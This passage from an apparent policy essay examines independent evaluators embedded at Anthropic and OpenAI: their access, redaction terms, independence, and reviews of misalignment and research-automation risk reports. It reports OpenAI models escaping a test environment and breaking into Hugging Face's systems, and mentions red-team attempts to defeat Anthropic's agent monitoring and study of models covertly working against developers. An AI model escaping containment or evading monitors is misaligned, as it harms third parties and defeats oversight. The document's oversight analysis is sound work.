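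An NGO could not easily have run this test, because Anthropic had switched off safeguards that protect its public models. Government institutes can get that kind of access partly because they can keep secrets, but this doesn't require the negotiation over the terms to be secret too. A government could publish the agreement and black out the few clauses that would help an attacker.

### Assessors inside the companies

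Since 2026, companies have also let in independent evaluators. An embedded assessor works inside an AI company with some of an employee's access, under an agreement on what the assessor may publish. These assessors watch what the company does but don't attend its talks with governments. They could therefore report that a company's monitoring missed something, but not that a minister had asked for better monitoring and then dropped the demand.

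The practice began on a small scale. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses, as Charnock and colleagues report. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI after its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The two groups couldn't question the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data.

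After that incident, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. The company cannot veto the team's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

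OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the company keeps the right to redact confidential information and to request delays before publication.

| Assessor and company | Team and length | Subject | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Risks from Anthropic's models | No veto; narrow redactions |
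| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Redactions; OpenAI must confirm what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; monitoring | Redactions and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from December | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
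| Goodfire at OpenAI | No published length | Training runs, by studying the inside of the model | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

The most unusual rule covers conversations with staff. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for three days, and Apollo can verify this in the logs, it can report the gap, subject to redaction. If Apollo has no logs and OpenAI declines to confirm the gap, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

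This is partly reasonable, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip. But it also lets the company control the evidence that is least likely to appear in records. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. An employee worried about a manager is unlikely to raise the concern if OpenAI has to be involved.

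Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Giving assessors access to Slack might lead employees to discuss sensitive matters elsewhere, as EU trade officials did when they moved such discussions to the phone once the public could request their emails.

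*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides on each request for more access, although Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even the most worrying ones, but the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted report.

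Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to describe one's own limits as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo had already used that right by 4 December, when EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, by Apollo's account, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot so far that the group might be unable to reach a firm conclusion. If Apollo had lacked that right, readers might have taken an inconclusive report in the spring as mild reassurance.

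### What withheld material changed

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best evidence of how access affects an outsider's judgement. Anthropic publishes these reports to argue that the risks from its models are low. It also keeps a fuller, unpublished version, and METR has read both.

The October 2026 review covered the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report. Their best guess, in agreement with Anthropic, was that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause one, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling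 out misalignment".

Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could have reached the same verdict on the overall risk, but would have trusted the monitoring too much. That error would matter more with a later model capable of doing serious damage.

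An earlier review shows that outside reviewers can also find errors in a company's evidence. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February report on the risk from AI that automates research, using some non-public material. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed with the company's conclusion because of later evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests. It said it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone.

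By November, METR had much more information. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes METR's access from August to late October, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. In its public report, Anthropic had stated that AI sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. From the private figures, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

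The difference between 1.97 and "less than two" is small, but Anthropic used a factor of two as a warning line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors speed up their work. METR noted that this left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". NPR reported that the conclusions had nevertheless raised concern about AI that builds its own successors, and that some people in the field were calling for new regulation.

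The formal terms were worse in October, when Anthropic could have vetoed the review altogether. Yet it redacted nothing, and METR changed only minor wording and some of its methodology after the company's comments. The subject probably explains the difference, since figures on the pace of research are more useful to a competitor than examples of poor monitoring. Outsiders therefore can't judge a publication rule by one report, because a company can allow full publication until a finding threatens its business.

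### Does dependence on access soften criticism?

Evaluators need the company's permission to do this work again next year, which could make them more cautious even if they care only about the public. Suppose a harsh report would be worth 2 units to the public now, and the evaluator expects to produce four more reports worth 1 unit each. If the harsh report carries a 40% chance of losing access, the expected loss is 1.6 units, and the evaluator should publish. At 60%, the expected loss is 2.4 units, and the same evaluator might soften the report.

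In Perry and Samuelson's model, a watching audience gains its power from being able to end the talks. In the arrangement between Anthropic and METR, the company is the one that can end it. Anthropic compares METR to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, mainly objects that Anthropic can send METR away, while a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that hosts some of them. Financial auditors with such ties might have to withdraw.

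Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Refusing that much money is some evidence of independence. But Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, since OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of its findings.

METR's record so far counts against the strongest version of this worry. It called its host's report "far from adequate", which an evaluator afraid to criticize its host would be unlikely to do. But outsiders cannot compare the published reviews with what METR would have written if it did not need to return. The pressure will also grow if the risks do, because a finding that a model is dangerous would hurt the company far more than a finding that the company's evidence is weak.

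Publication rights reduce the problem but don't remove it. A company that can't veto a report gains less from having a friendly evaluator, and if it must let the evaluator describe the redactions, each one has a downside for the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the top that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to the conclusions. These rights don't help if the company chooses another evaluator next time, and they don't guarantee that anyone will act on the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges the second danger.

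A legal duty to hire an auditor would help more. Charnock and colleagues cite SB 315, an Illinois measure that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. A company could still replace a critical auditor with a gentler one, but it would always have to hire one. They also recommend detailed public reports at least every three months, with only sensitive information redacted, and a way for assessors to raise serious concerns with the company's board and, if the board fails to act, with a government body. Reporting to a government body would bring assessors closest to the role of an observer. A government negotiating with a company over its safeguards would have a report from someone who had seen them, even if that person never took part in the talks.
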